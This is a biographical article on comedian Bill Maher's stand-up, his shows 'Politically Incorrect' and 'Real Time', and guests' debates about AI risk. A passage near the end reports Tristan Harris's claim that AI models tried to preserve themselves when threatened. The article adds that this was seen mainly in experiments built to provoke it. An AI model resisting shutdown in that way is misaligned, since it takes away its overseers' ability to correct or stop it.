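# Bill Maher: his career in comedy and political television, and how he came to warn about AI

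## Stand-up comedy and "Politically Incorrect", 1979 to 2002

Bill Maher (born 20 January 1956) is an American stand-up comedian who has hosted political talk shows for more than thirty years. He created "Politically Incorrect", which ran from 1993 to 2002, first on the cable channel Comedy Central and then on the broadcast network ABC. Since 2003 he has hosted "Real Time with Bill Maher" on the subscription channel HBO, where in recent years he has warned about artificial intelligence. He is roughly a moderate liberal with some libertarian views. On 28 June 2026 he received the Mark Twain Prize for American Humor, in effect a lifetime award for comedy, at the Kennedy Center in Washington. Jay Leno and Louis C.K., two of the comedians who roasted him that night, said he stands out because he is willing to mock both liberals and conservatives and to have both on his show, according to NPR's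 *Trump's name is off Kennedy Center, but he's still center stage* (2026).

### From the clubs to a show of his own

Maher grew up in River Vale, New Jersey, the son of a network news editor and a nurse, and graduated from Cornell University in 1978 with a degree in English and history. By 1979 he was hosting at Catch a Rising Star, a New York comedy club. In 1982 he began appearing on Johnny Carson's and David Letterman's late-night shows, which gave him a national audience.

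Maher then found acting work, most of it small, including the film "D.C. Cab" (1983), episodes of "Murder, She Wrote" and a part in "Cannibal Women in the Avocado Jungle of Death". Two of the minor jobs look more relevant to his later career. In 1984 he was announcer and sidekick on a short-lived Disney Channel series with Steve Allen, a founder of the late-night talk show, and in 1990 he hosted a CBS talk show called "Midnight Hour". Allen was later a guest on "Politically Incorrect" several times, according to The American Prospect's *Economically Incorrect* (2002).

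### A cocktail party about politics

In 1993 Comedy Central had been on the air for two years and was short of original programmes. Maher's idea became its first signature show, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Politically Incorrect with Bill Maher*. Each half-hour opened with Maher alone, telling jokes about the day's news. He then brought on four guests, who sat in a semicircle and argued with him and each other about topics he had picked. Television people call such guests the panel, to distinguish them from a guest the host interviews alone.

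The producers of "Politically Incorrect" wanted it to resemble a cocktail party, and they chose panellists partly because they were not experts on politics. Celebrities discussed politics, usually next to somebody who did so professionally, whereas pundit shows relied on professionals and ordinary talk shows had celebrities discuss their latest film. The first broadcast, on 25 July 1993, put the comedians Jerry Seinfeld and Larry Miller beside the radio personality Robin Quivers and the Republican strategist Ed Rollins.

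The format made stars hard to book. Publicists feared that a star would say something stupid or have nothing to say, and the star could promote a film more safely elsewhere. In *Maher wraps up a few thoughts as 'Politically Incorrect' nears end*, Brownfield (2002) went through a list of names with Maher. George Clooney had come once, Julia Roberts and Brad Pitt had never come, and John Travolta had taken five minutes to explain why he felt uncomfortable doing the show, though he watched it. The regulars were people who liked to air their opinions, such as the columnist Arianna Huffington, who appeared 42 times.

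Comedy Central ran the show weekly at first, then nightly from the third season. Production moved from New York to Los Angeles in January 1996. After 411 episodes, the show switched to ABC in January 1997, where it aired at 12:05 a.m., right after Ted Koppel's news programme "Nightline". The switch gave it ten times the potential audience. Maher has said that someone warned him at the time that viewers would turn off a host with political opinions. He repeated the story in an interview covered in The Daily Beast's *Bill Maher Flames 'Liberal' Late-Night Hosts*.

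"Politically Incorrect" changed little on screen, and ABC's censors hardly interfered, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications. But Maher now had to satisfy both advertisers, on whom a broadcast network depends, and affiliates, the local stations that carry its programmes to most homes and can refuse to air one. Two monitors from ABC and one acting for the advertisers checked the show's content every night. General Motors alone accounted for about $6 million of the $47 million that advertisers spent on the show in 2000. In 1999 the producers began touring the affiliates' cities to hold try-outs for a "Citizen Panelist", a local resident who would win a seat on the show. Viewers had asked for this, but the producers may also have wanted to win the stations' favour.

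Maher had already tested the patience of sponsors and stations when he returned to the air after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His jokes about the Church had angered the Catholic League, and earlier that year he had to apologise for comparing mentally disabled children to dogs.

### The remark of 17 September 2001

President George W. Bush had promised to punish "those responsible for these cowardly acts", and Congress had passed a resolution that also used the word "cowardly", according to ABC News' *Terror Attacks Spark Cowardly Debate*. Maher's first show back aired six days after the attacks. He left one of the four guest chairs empty for Barbara Olson, a conservative commentator and frequent panellist who had died on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

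Dinesh D'Souza, a conservative author and former Reagan administration policy analyst, raised the subject. The Los Angeles Times' *Troubled Timing Takes Maher Beyond 'Politically Incorrect'* printed the exchange in order. D'Souza said that people kept calling the hijackers cowards, and Maher said this was not true. D'Souza agreed, saying that the men had been willing to die and none had backed out. "Exactly," said Maher. D'Souza called them warriors, then argued that Americans should not blame themselves for the attack. Maher replied to that last point, "We have been the cowards, lobbing cruise missiles from 2,000 miles away." He added that staying in the plane as it hit the building was not cowardly, and told D'Souza, "You're right."

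In the exchange, D'Souza said the hijackers were not cowards and Maher agreed, but only Maher said that "we" were. When Maher complained to D'Souza on HBO in 2012 that a word of support would have helped, D'Souza replied that the trouble had come from bringing up the American military, which he had not done. Mediaite's *If Bill Maher Made The Same Controversial 9/11 Comments Today* describes Maher as unconvinced, but D'Souza was probably right about what angered people.

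Nobody in the building seems to have noticed a problem. None of the nine media outlets backstage raised an alarm that night, and neither did the three monitors or the ABC executive in charge. Dan Patrick, a conservative talk-radio host in Houston who had watched at home, raised it the next morning. He told his listeners to call Sears and FedEx, which he chose only because he remembered seeing their commercials after the segment.

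FedEx pulled its advertising that day, Tuesday. Sears received about 50 calls, most of them from Houston and some from people who did not know the programme's name. It reviewed the tape and withdrew its ads on Wednesday. The company's spokeswoman wrote a three-sentence statement for the Houston press, and the story became national within two days of the calls. She thought another wire service had picked up the statement and sent it across the country.

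Maher apologised on that same Wednesday, in writing and then on air. ABC wanted him to read the written statement from a teleprompter, but he refused and made much the same statement in his own words, saying he had never meant to call the men and women of the armed forces anything but courageous. ABC News' *Maher Apologizes for 'Cowards' Remark* quotes him as saying that his targets were the government, elected officials and the people who wanted a giant missile shield. He told Elber (2001), of the Associated Press, that he "should have been more specific". He apologised for his wording but never withdrew his criticism of policy.

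ABC issued a statement defending the show as a forum for diverse opinions, but 17 affiliates dropped it, and nine were still refusing to air it six months later. Next TV's *Citadel yanks Maher show* reported that Citadel Communications took the programme off its three ABC stations, partly over the remark and partly over what the company considered waffling in the apology.

Accounts conflict about WJLA in Washington, the most prominent of them. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2001 that WJLA had the show back on by the following Monday, but the newspaper wrote in May 2002 that the station had never restored it. The earlier report is more likely to be right about September, because a reporter at the White House that week also described the show's removal there as brief. WJLA may have dropped it again later.

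That reporter was questioning Ari Fleischer, Bush's press secretary, on 26 September. He asked how the president had reacted to Maher's announcement that members of the armed forces "who deal with missiles are cowards", which was harsher than what Maher had said. Fleischer replied that he had not discussed it with the president or seen a transcript, but that if the press reports were right, it was a terrible thing to say. He added that Americans "need to watch what they say, watch what they do", according to the transcript of CNN's *America's New War* (2001).

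Critics of the administration quoted Fleischer's line for years as a threat against dissent. A Slate column written for the fifth anniversary of the attacks called this a canard. It said Fleischer was referring back to his answer, earlier in the same briefing, to a question about John Cooksey, a Republican congressman who had mocked turbans while arguing for ethnic profiling. Fleischer did mention that question when he delivered the line, but this doesn't show that he was only asking for good manners. He was answering a question about Maher, and he was speaking for a president who was preparing for war. The White House did not drive the sponsors away, however, since FedEx and Sears had already been gone for a week.

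### The end of the show

ABC kept "Politically Incorrect" on the air through the winter, with fewer stations and sponsors. General Motors and the drug company Schering-Plough had also left, and The American Prospect estimated ABC's total loss from the affair at $10 million.

In March 2002 news broke that ABC had offered David Letterman the hour that "Nightline" and "Politically Incorrect" occupied. Letterman stayed at CBS. ABC gave "Nightline" a two-year commitment but kept quiet about Maher, whose contract ran to the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABC Eyes Replacement for 'Politically Incorrect'* (2002). On 14 May ABC announced that Jimmy Kimmel, co-host of Comedy Central's "The Man Show", would take over the slot in January 2003.

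The last original episode aired on Friday 28 June 2002. Reuters' *Bill Maher Plans Low-Profile ABC Exit* gave that date in advance, citing ABC, and reported that the episode would be taped the day before and followed by a week of repeats. CBS News' *Politically Annihilated*, which includes an interview with Maher after the Thursday taping, also gives Friday as the air date. The closing date is sometimes given as 5 July, which counts the repeats. The Museum of Broadcast Communications gives December 2002, probably confusing the show's end with the month the contract ran out.

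### Why ABC ended it

In May 2002 Maher pointed out to the Los Angeles Times that his ratings had not fallen, and said nobody would ever convince him that controversy had nothing to do with the cancellation (*'Politically Incorrect' Canceled; ABC Goes With Jimmy Kimmel*, 2002). He still blamed the controversy in September 2025, when Fox News reported his joke that he "got canceled before cancel even had a culture".

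According to CBS News' *ABC Axes 'Politically Incorrect'*, ABC chairman Lloyd Braun said on the day of the cancellation that Maher's comments had played no part and that the network had decided "to go with straight entertainment programming in late-night". Later accounts, including Bukszpan's *19 kids and cancelled* (2015), say instead that the network cited low ratings. In private, ABC told the producers that the show was losing money.

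Ratings alone do not explain the show's cancellation well. In the Nielsen figures that Brownfield reports, its audience fell from a little over 3 million viewers in 1996–97 to about 2.5 million in 2001–02, a drop of roughly a sixth. ABC's prime-time entertainment in the half-hour before the local news lost 18 percent over a similar period, according to the Pew Research Center's *Why We Need 'Nightline'* (2002), so Maher's show was losing viewers at about the same rate as the network. Some of the loss may have come from the boycott, since 17 stations dropped the show. When the trouble started, the show was drawing close to 3 million viewers a night, and ABC had recently renewed it for two years.

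The claim about money is stronger. Pew Research Center, citing internal ABC numbers, wrote in March 2002 that "Politically Incorrect" was losing money while "Nightline" was on course to make $13 million. The American Prospect called Maher's show a steady revenue generator. Both can be true, because a programme can bring in revenue every year and still cost more than it earns. But all the evidence for a loss dates from after September 2001. If the $10 million estimate is roughly right, the affair cost ABC the equivalent of a fifth of what advertisers had spent on the show in 2000, which could easily have turned a small profit into a loss. No published figure shows what the show earned before the remark, so the loss may itself have been a result of the remark.

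Personal dislike is another explanation for the cancellation. The News From ME blog post *Incorrect But Only Politically* quotes an unnamed friend at ABC who said that no one on the executive floor had ever liked Maher or thought of him as an ABC star. Earlier reporting supports this after-the-fact gossip. In September 2001, eight months before the cancellation, sources close to the show told the Los Angeles Times that it had no advocate in upper management and that the network would have preferred somebody less abrasive after "Nightline". Ted Koppel, the host of "Nightline", would not mention Maher's programme before signing off. The executive who had brought the show to ABC had also left by the end, which insiders considered a key reason for its demise.

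The Letterman bid is the best evidence for ABC's version, because the network was also ready to displace "Nightline", which was profitable and had insulted nobody. ABC did want an entertainer who could draw younger viewers, especially men aged 18 to 34, and it might have replaced Maher at the end of his contract whatever he had said. But executives who disliked him had renewed his contract not long before September 2001, and the big change after that was the loss of sponsors and stations. Most likely, the remark did not end the show by itself but removed the commercial case for keeping a host whom nobody at ABC wanted to defend. Marilyn Wilson, an executive producer, said something similar in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Politically Incorrect' signs off, but its humor carries on*: a show with that title has a line in the sand, and crossing it once too often has consequences.

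Maher had tired of the format. He told Brownfield that 22 minutes, the show's length without commercials, was too confining, and that audiences wanted to hear more from him about the president and less from Carrot Top, a prop comedian who had been a frequent panellist. He wanted "a little less clutter". He was already rumoured to be moving to HBO, which was funded by subscriptions and had no sponsors or affiliates to lose.

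## "Real Time with Bill Maher", and his podcast, specials and books

HBO first aired "Real Time with Bill Maher" on 21 February 2003, less than eight months after "Politically Incorrect" ended. Maher again argued about the news with guests, but he now had a full hour without commercials, and he and his guests could swear.

The guests changed too. Maher told the radio interviewer Terry Gross that he much preferred serious, well-informed people to the random celebrities on his old panels. In 2026 his guests included Vice President JD Vance, former vice president Mike Pence, Senators Ted Cruz and John Fetterman, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. Actors and musicians still appear, but usually no more than one a week.

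The first ten episodes also had a correspondent, the comedian Paul F. Tompkins, and closed with a set by another stand-up. HBO soon dropped both, and the basic order of the show has hardly changed since. Early reviews were mixed, and Nancy Franklin complained in The New Yorker that the new show simply had more of Maher in it.

### One episode in order

In a typical episode, on 23 October 2026, Maher opened alone with jokes about the news, as he had on "Politically Incorrect". He said President Trump's approval rating was so low that only 1 percent of Republicans were mentioning him in their ads. He also said he was a little hurt that Trump, who kept praising other men's physiques, had sat through a four-hour dinner with him and said nothing about his. *Trump calls Bill Maher "total loser" after White House dinners* (Whisnant, 2026) quotes both jokes.

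The one-on-one interview came next, that week with Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary. The guest is often someone with a book, a campaign or a record to defend. In August it was the president of Wesleyan University, who had written a history of the student, according to The Futon Critic's *REAL TIME WITH BILL MAHER August 28 Episode Lineup* (2026).

Maher then moved to the table for the panel, which in October was Steve Hilton, a conservative commentator, and Andy Beshear, the Democratic governor of Kentucky. For much of its run the show had three panellists, and from 2013 another guest joined halfway through. Since the pandemic it has usually had two, often one from each side, with Maher as the third and frequently deciding voice. Partway through the discussion, he does a short comedy piece, typically a set of fake products based on something in the news.

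The hour ends with New Rules, a series of short jokes, each phrased as a rule that Maher wants people to follow. The last rule turns into a scripted editorial of about eight minutes. Guests can't interrupt him or change the subject as they can in the rest of the show, so he can make a complete argument, with a joke at each step. This is why his most quoted positions, including his recent warnings about AI, tend to come from the last rule.

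The panel needs people in a room, whereas the editorial needs only Maher and his writers, so two disruptions affected them differently. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in the winter of 2007–08, Maher returned in January without them. He kept the interviews and the panel but dropped New Rules and the editorial for five episodes. In the spring and summer of 2020, when the pandemic forced him to work from his home in Beverly Hills, he dropped the panel and delivered New Rules from his garden.

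After the broadcast, Maher, the panel and the interview guest spend ten to fifteen minutes on viewers' questions in a segment called Overtime. It began in 2006 as a live chat on HBO's website. CNN, which then had the same owner as HBO, added it to its Friday-night schedule in 2023. Overtime is looser than the show, and the interview guest joins the panel's conversation, so the panelists can challenge the guest too.

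### Influence on elections

Maher has tried several times to affect an election, or at least to warn about one. In September 2010 Christine O'Donnell, a conservative activist and former "Politically Incorrect" guest, won the Republican primary for a Senate seat in Delaware. Three days later Maher aired a clip from October 1999 in which she told that show's panel that she had dabbled in witchcraft. He said he would show another clip every week until she agreed to come on "Real Time".

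The clip got O'Donnell mocked across the country. She answered with a commercial that began "I'm not a witch", which inspired many parodies, and she later said it had backfired. She received more press coverage than any other candidate in that year's midterms and lost to the Democrat Chris Coons by about 17 points. But polls from around the time of the primary, before Maher aired the clip, already had her behind by double digits. The clip probably affected how people remember the race more than it affected the result. When O'Donnell finally came on the show in September 2012, Maher apologised for the publicity and said he would not have aired the clip if he had known it would overshadow her campaign.

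In 2014 Maher's show ran "Flip a District", which asked viewers to nominate the member of Congress who most deserved to lose, and then campaigned against the one selected. Scott Carter, the executive producer, told The New York Times that members of both parties were eligible but that, with these viewers voting, a Republican was much more likely. John Kline, a Minnesota Republican, was chosen. He won by about 17 points, roughly twice his 2012 margin. Republicans did well everywhere that year, so the campaign may not have helped him, but it clearly didn't hurt him. A national audience of subscribers includes few voters from any one district, and most of the voters in Kline's district who watched Maher probably didn't need persuading to vote against him.

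Maher's best-known prediction was that Trump would not concede if he lost the 2020 election. He warned of this repeatedly well before the vote, when many people considered the idea far-fetched, and kept asking guests what the country would do if it happened. Trump lost in November 2020 and, as Maher had predicted, refused to concede. He spent two months trying to overturn the result, until his supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. There is little sign that Maher's warnings made a difference. The officials and judges who upheld the result did so because it was their legal duty, and Congress reformed the rules for counting electoral votes only in 2022, after the attack.

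Maher had old tape that nobody else had in the O'Donnell case, but in the other two he had only an argument and an audience, and neither was enough to change what happened.

### Audience, awards and contract

That audience is smaller than it was, though the published figures measure different things. The Los Angeles Times' *Bill Maher gets two more seasons of ‘Real Time’ on HBO* (2012) gives "Real Time" an average "gross" audience of 4.1 million viewers an episode in 2012, a type of total that adds repeats and later viewing to the first showing. In early 2018 the first showing alone drew between 1.8 and 2 million. The 2025 ratings in the online episode guide *Real Time with Bill Maher season 23* range from 366,000 to 725,000. Mediaite's *Not a Rerun* puts the average in the months before May 2026 at 500,000 to 600,000.

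So the first showing has lost around two-thirds of its viewers since 2018. Much of the loss must come from people leaving cable television for streaming, which these ratings do not count. When HBO renewed the show in January 2026, it cited "continued audience growth", according to Warner Bros. Discovery's *REAL TIME WITH BILL MAHER Renewed Through 2028*, but gave no number. The claim could be true of streaming or of the show's total reach, but it is not true of the Friday broadcast.

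CNN's Saturday repeat of *Real Time* can draw more viewers than the original broadcast. One repeat in April 2025 had 900,000 viewers and was the network's most-watched prime-time programme that week, according to LateNighter's *Real Time With Bill Maher Repeat Tops CNN’s Weekly Ratings*. When Trump called Maher a "low-ratings" host in 2026, Maher joked, "Yours is 35 percent!", according to Fox News' *The feud between Trump and Maher is heating up again*.

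Maher has been nominated for 41 Emmys and has won one, in 2014, as an executive producer of "Vice", an HBO documentary news series. He has never won for "Real Time", although Emmy voters nominated it for best variety series every year from 2005 to 2014. The Mark Twain Prize, which he received in June 2026, was therefore the first major award for his comedy. The White House had at first denied reports that he would get it.

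The January 2026 renewal runs through 2028. It gave Maher the longest contract of any current late-night host, a few months longer than those of Jimmy Fallon and Seth Meyers, according to LateNighter's *HBO Renews Real Time With Bill Maher Through 2028*. Only "Real Sports with Bryant Gumbel", which ended after 29 seasons, has run longer on HBO. The season finale on 20 November 2026 was the 750th episode.

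Since the contract was signed, Skydance, which also controls CBS, has bought HBO's parent. It completed the purchase on 6 October 2026 and wants to save at least $6 billion a year within three years. Rosenzweig (2026) reports in *CNN’s 'Have I Got News for You' Faces Uncertain Future* that the comedy panel show CNN created to follow Maher's repeats ended its season without a renewal for the first time, despite record ratings. Nobody has reported a threat to "Real Time".

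### His politics, and the criticism from both sides

Maher usually avoids labels and calls himself "practical". He backed John Kerry in 2004 and Barack Obama in 2008, and in 2012 he gave $1 million to a group supporting Obama's re-election. He describes himself as an environmentalist and has served on the board of the animal-rights group PETA. He takes the libertarian position that cannabis, gambling and prostitution should be legal. He also supports the death penalty.

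His disagreements with other liberals are mostly about speech and religion. He once said that "liberals protect people, and P.C. people protect feelings", and he insists that criticising Islam is no different from criticising any other set of ideas. He said "I'm not on anybody's team" in a trailer for the 2026 season, quoted by The Laconia Daily Sun.

The worst scandal of Maher's HBO years began on 2 June 2017, during a live interview with Ben Sasse, a Republican senator from Nebraska. Sasse invited him to come and work in the fields there, and Maher jokingly called himself a house slave, using the N-word. The next day Maher apologised, and HBO called the remark "completely inexcusable and tasteless" and said it would cut it from repeats. Al Franken, then a Democratic senator, withdrew from the following week's show. On that show Maher apologised again and let the writer Michael Eric Dyson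 and the rapper Ice Cube tell him at length why the joke was wrong.

HBO condemned Maher within a day but kept him, whereas in 2001 ABC had defended him in public, lost sponsors and stations, and dropped him within a year. A subscription channel loses money only if subscribers cancel, and few people cancel HBO over one of its programmes. It also mattered that Maher did not argue about the slur. In 2001 he had apologised for his wording but stood by his point.

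A more persistent complaint, made by both sides, is that he goes easy on the powerful people he interviews. In May 2026 Trump wrote that Gavin Newsom had boasted about California on the show and that Maher "never challenged him, not even a little bit". This was false. As Mediaite reported, Maher had asked Newsom how he would defend the state's petrol prices and rents, and told him to give up on its high-speed railway. Even two Fox News commentators praised him for it. But he introduced the point about the railway with "I say this as a friend", and he often handles politicians he likes this way, raising an awkward subject but seldom staying on it for long.

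In October, liberal outlets made the opposite complaint, about his interview with Leavitt. Christy (2026), writing for a conservative media watchdog in *Maher Tells Trump Meeting Critics 'F*** You', Triggers Liberals With Leavitt Interview*, defended Maher, saying he had listed several things on which he still opposed Trump.

### The dinners with Trump

Maher and Trump had insulted each other for years, and in 2013 Trump sued Maher for $5 million over a joke about an orangutan, then withdrew the suit. In the spring of 2025 Maher accepted an invitation to dinner at the White House, arranged by their mutual friend, the musician Kid Rock. On 11 April he spent twelve minutes of "Real Time" describing the dinner. He told viewers that Trump had been gracious, and that he found it hard to reconcile the man he met with the one on television.

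Josh Rogin, a Washington Post columnist on that night's panel, told Maher that Trump had used him as a prop and that being close to the president had swayed him. Maher angrily denied it, as LateNighter recounts. Ten days later the comedian Larry David published a satire in The New York Times about a guest who dines with Hitler and finds him charming. Maher was still calling David childish in November.

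Some viewers said they had stopped watching. Fox News' *Bill Maher calls people who stopped watching his show after his dinner* reports that Maher called them "idiots" and argued that they would have a case only if he no longer attacked Trump for things he thought were wrong. The ratings in *Real Time with Bill Maher season 23* are consistent with a small loss of viewers. The ten episodes before 11 April averaged about 610,000 viewers, and the four later ones with published figures averaged about 470,000. But those four aired between May and early August, when fewer people watch television, and the ratings for early 2026 suggest that most of the loss was temporary.

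On 15 October 2026 Maher went back for another dinner with Trump, joined by Kid Rock and the sports commentator Stephen A. Smith. He said he raised immigration enforcement, Afghanistan, the Supreme Court and the 2020 election. Whisnant reports that on the show the following week, Maher told his critics that he tells Trump in person what they only write in articles Trump won't see, and that he liked these dinners. He also told Leavitt that Trump "never interrupts, he never gets mad, he listens".

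Two days later Trump published a 1,300-word post calling Maher a "complete and total loser" and telling him not to call again. According to Whisnant, Trump claimed the dinner had lasted two hours at most but also called it a "good meeting". *Bill Maher, 70, Finally Fires Back at Epic Trump Meltdown* (Ornedo, 2026) describes how Maher went through a printout of the post on the next show and rebutted its claims.

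Maher's main defence holds up, since he did keep criticising Trump after the first dinner, and Trump's own outbursts are good evidence of that. Rogin's objection is harder to answer. Trump's manners at dinner are a poor guide to how he governs, yet Maher spent twelve minutes of a national programme on them. The argument for the dinners is that talking might help, but so far Maher hasn't pointed to anything Trump did differently after hearing him out.

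### The podcast, the specials, the film and the books

Maher launched the podcast "Club Random" in March 2022. He records it in the bar at his home with one guest at a time, and meant it to cover everything except politics. Guests have included Quentin Tarantino, Mike Tyson and William Shatner. Without a panel or a fixed hour, the conversation can wander, and Maher talks more about himself than he does on HBO. He still discusses politics at times, and in October 2026 he used the podcast to argue that Trump "needs more people like us, not less". In February 2024 he said he had decided not to release a two-hour conversation with Kanye West because of West's antisemitic comments. The following month he announced a podcast network, Club Random Studios.

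Maher started in stand-up and has made 13 solo specials for HBO since 1989. The latest, "Is Anyone Else Seeing This?", premiered on 10 January 2025 and received a Golden Globe nomination. Earlier ones include "I'm Swiss" (2005), "Live from Oklahoma" (2018) and "#Adulting" (2022). A special is like an hour-long version of the last New Rule, but Maher can try out the material on the road for months and cut whatever fails. In May 2024 he told Jerry Seinfeld on "Club Random" that he would stop performing stand-up after that year, which would make the January 2025 special his last.

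In the documentary "Religulous" (2008), directed by Larry Charles, Maher travelled to churches, shrines and a creationist museum to question believers about their faith. The crew had approached many of them under a false title, "A Spiritual Journey", without mentioning Maher. The film took about $13 million at American cinemas, a lot for a documentary. The interviews make good comedy but are a poor test of religion, because the film-makers chose the believers and edited their answers, and Maher ends the film by arguing his own view.

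His first book, "True Story" (1994), is a novel about young comedians in New York around 1979, the world he had started in. In "When You Ride Alone You Ride with bin Laden" (2002), published between his two shows, he paired short essays with posters in the style of the Second World War and argued that the government should be asking civilians for sacrifices. "New Rules" (2005) and "The New New Rules" (2011) collect jokes from the segment. "What This Comedian Said Will Shock You" (2024) reworks years of the closing editorials into chapters by subject.

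## How AI came onto "Real Time", 2023 to March 2026

Elon Musk was the interview guest on "Real Time" on 28 April 2023, and he and Maher discussed AI late in the conversation. The month before, Musk and hundreds of other people in technology had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing models more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Maher returned to AI in at least nine more episodes before the end of March 2026. For most of that time he asked other people about the danger. His own editorials on AI were about what chatbots were doing to people's vanity and love lives.

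### Elon Musk, April 2023

The letter reflected a worry about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Some people estimate the probability that AI wipes out humanity or does comparable harm, a figure known as P(doom). Others think the subject is a waste of time. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, who called debating extinction "an absurd use of our time". Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google that year to warn about the technology, also opposed the pause, because he thought the research would happen in China instead. In June Musk said he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause and had only wanted his view on the record.

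On Maher's show, Musk made a milder proposal. He argued that if AI might endanger the public, "some regulatory body" should watch the companies so that they don't cut corners. InsideHook's *Elon Musk Visited “Real Time” To Talk AI and Social Media* describes the two men's views on AI as overlapping, but quotes only Musk on the subject.

Maher and Musk spent most of the interview on what Musk calls the "woke mind virus", his term for hostility to merit and free speech. Maher told Musk, "I think you're right about almost everything", and wrote afterwards that he had wanted him as a guest more than anyone else, according to Mediaite's *‘Back To You Being a Genius’*. Jacobin's *Bill Maher’s Slobbering Elon Musk Interview Was an Insult to Our Intelligence* complained that Maher had dropped his usual irreverence for about twenty minutes in front of one of the world's richest men.

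The complaint looks fair, at least on AI. Musk had registered an AI company in March, the same month as the letter, and neither InsideHook nor Mediaite mentions Maher asking him about it. Maher did say that he didn't understand Musk's wish for people to have more babies and raise them on Mars, and that led to the talk of AI.

About 800,000 people watched the first showing. Four days later Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly to limit the studios' use of AI, and "Real Time" stayed off the air until 29 September.

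### Extinction, nanotechnology and jobs, 2023 to 2024

On 13 October 2023, two weeks after the return, Maher interviewed Tristan Harris, co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. Harris had been best known as a critic of social media. Last Night On's *Is Real Time with Bill Maher new tonight, October 13?* (2023) counted this as his fourth visit, and one of the earlier ones was in September 2021.

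Harris talked about how fast AI was improving and said it held both promise and danger. Maher asked whether it could lead to an extinction event. According to CryptoRank's *Bill Maher Takes On Israel-Palestine and AI Dangers*, Harris didn't answer directly and left viewers to look into it online. CryptoRank's account gives little detail, so Harris may have said more.

Maher's editorial that night was about people who stay at home with their phones, deliveries and streamed films. He told them to "go play outside". In both of his later editorials on chatbots, he again complained that technology lets people avoid each other.

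On 28 June 2024 the interview guest was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had predicted for decades that people would merge with machines and had a new book out, "The Singularity Is Nearer". Maher joked that he had only ever thought about AI because of "the one Spielberg movie I didn't like", but he had asked Harris about extinction eight months earlier.

InsideHook's *Bill Maher and Ray Kurzweil Debated AI on a New "Real Time"* describes Maher growing more sceptical during the interview. Kurzweil said people would become "a lot more intelligent" by combining their minds with AI, though he conceded that AI did not make art as a master would. Maher raised "grey goo", a long-feared nanotechnology disaster in which microscopic machines copy themselves without limit and consume everything around them. Kurzweil answered that nuclear weapons also threatened humanity, but that disaster had not happened.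 Maher replied that AI has no version of mutually assured destruction.

This was probably the best point Maher made about AI in these years. Under mutually assured destruction, two countries can each destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither dares to strike first. This deters only an enemy who wants to survive and whom the victim can identify. It wouldn't stop a self-copying machine or a laboratory accident. It might still restrain two governments that threaten each other with AI weapons, but Kurzweil's comparison fails for the danger he and Maher were discussing.

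They also disagreed about work. Kurzweil said that technology had always hurt some industries and created new jobs. When Maher asked what the new jobs would be, Kurzweil didn't name any and said he didn't see it as humans against AI. The weakness in his argument is the appeal to history. Displaced workers found new jobs because people could still do some things better than machines, and a superintelligence might leave very few of those things. His failure to name the new jobs isn't a serious fault, since nobody in 1900 could have listed the occupations of 2000.

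Maher also worried that people who lived mostly in virtual worlds would neglect their bodies, and said he wasn't sure he wanted "to live in this brave new world". When Kurzweil promised that AI would make sex better, Maher said he was "not sure for everyone".

Three months later, on 27 September 2024, the panel discussed AI. The guests were Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose new book "Nexus" was a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. Maher brought up a warning about AI that President Biden had given at the United Nations that week. Harari said that people tend to solve a problem and then discover it was the wrong one. When Maher asked what the right one was, Harari replied that AI is "not a tool, it's an agent". He said it can make decisions by itself, so the methods that worked for earlier inventions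 may not work for it.

Bremmer wanted the United States and China to discuss AI arms control soon. An agreement would address Hinton's objection to the pause, because neither country would be stopping alone, but somebody would have to negotiate it and check that both sides comply. According to InsideHook's *This Week’s “Real Time With Bill Maher” Covered the Local*, Harari and Bremmer defended the UN that night, while Maher called it a "joke" but didn't want to abolish it.

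### Chatbots as lovers, and robots with a grudge

Maher's first editorial on AI, "In Love with A.I.", aired on Valentine's Day 2025. He had noticed reports that more and more American women were having or role-playing romances with chatbots. Why Evolution Is True's *Bill Maher's Latest Rule* (2025) summarises the nine-minute piece as a contrast between real men, who cheat and dress like John Fetterman, the senator known for wearing hoodies and shorts, and AI boyfriends, who are caring and have whatever temperament a woman likes. Most of the jokes were about men, and Maher used AI mainly to make them look worse by comparison.

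On 9 May the panel discussed robots and AI. Maher said that the robots were going to fight back and that he no longer swore at his car. He also mentioned a rise in hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make confidently. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman who is Catholic, said that the television host Chris Cuomo had wished him a happy Hanukkah after ChatGPT told Cuomo that Lawler was Jewish. Lawler called for more regulation. Maher took comfort that "we can still unplug them", according to InsideHook's *“Real Time With Bill Maher” Covered AI Hallucinations and Robot Uprisings*.

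Maher brought up the car again on 6 June, when he told the comedian Whitney Cummings that he now treated it "very politely" and that this was "sick". Cummings owns a robot built to look like her. InsideHook's *Whitney Cummings and Bill Maher Talked Robots on a New “Real Time”* (2025) also covers the panel, on which the conservative writer Jonah Goldberg pointed out that the heads of AI companies have an interest in exaggerating what their products can do. Maher and both panellists wanted guardrails but disagreed about how AI would affect employment. When Goldberg assured Maher that AI wouldn't replace him, Maher said, "I'm not typical." He thought AI could already write jokes, but not good ones.

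Harris came back on 1 August 2025, and Maher asked what had changed since his last visit. Harris answered "AI uncontrollability", meaning that AI models had tried to preserve themselves when threatened. He said, "It's not about one company; it's about the nature of AI itself." If Harris was right, Maher's line twelve weeks earlier about unplugging them was much less comforting. But at the time, researchers had seen such behaviour mainly in experiments designed to provoke it. Those experiments showed that models could resist being shut down, but gave little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

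According to InsideHook's *Bill Maher Returned From Summer Break With AI On His Mind*, Maher said, "This has been in every movie since I was a teenager!" and added that he feared some people's brains would atrophy. The films are weak evidence that AI is dangerous, since screenwriters need a villain whether or not it is. His worry about atrophy was closer to what he had been saying in his editorials.

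They also discussed the race with China. Harris argued that it mattered which country was "better at governing the technology", not simply which had the most advanced AI. That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't answer Hinton's point, because governing AI carefully may slow a country down while its rival carries on. The first showing had the smallest published audience of that season, less than half of Musk's.

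### The flattering toaster, August 2025

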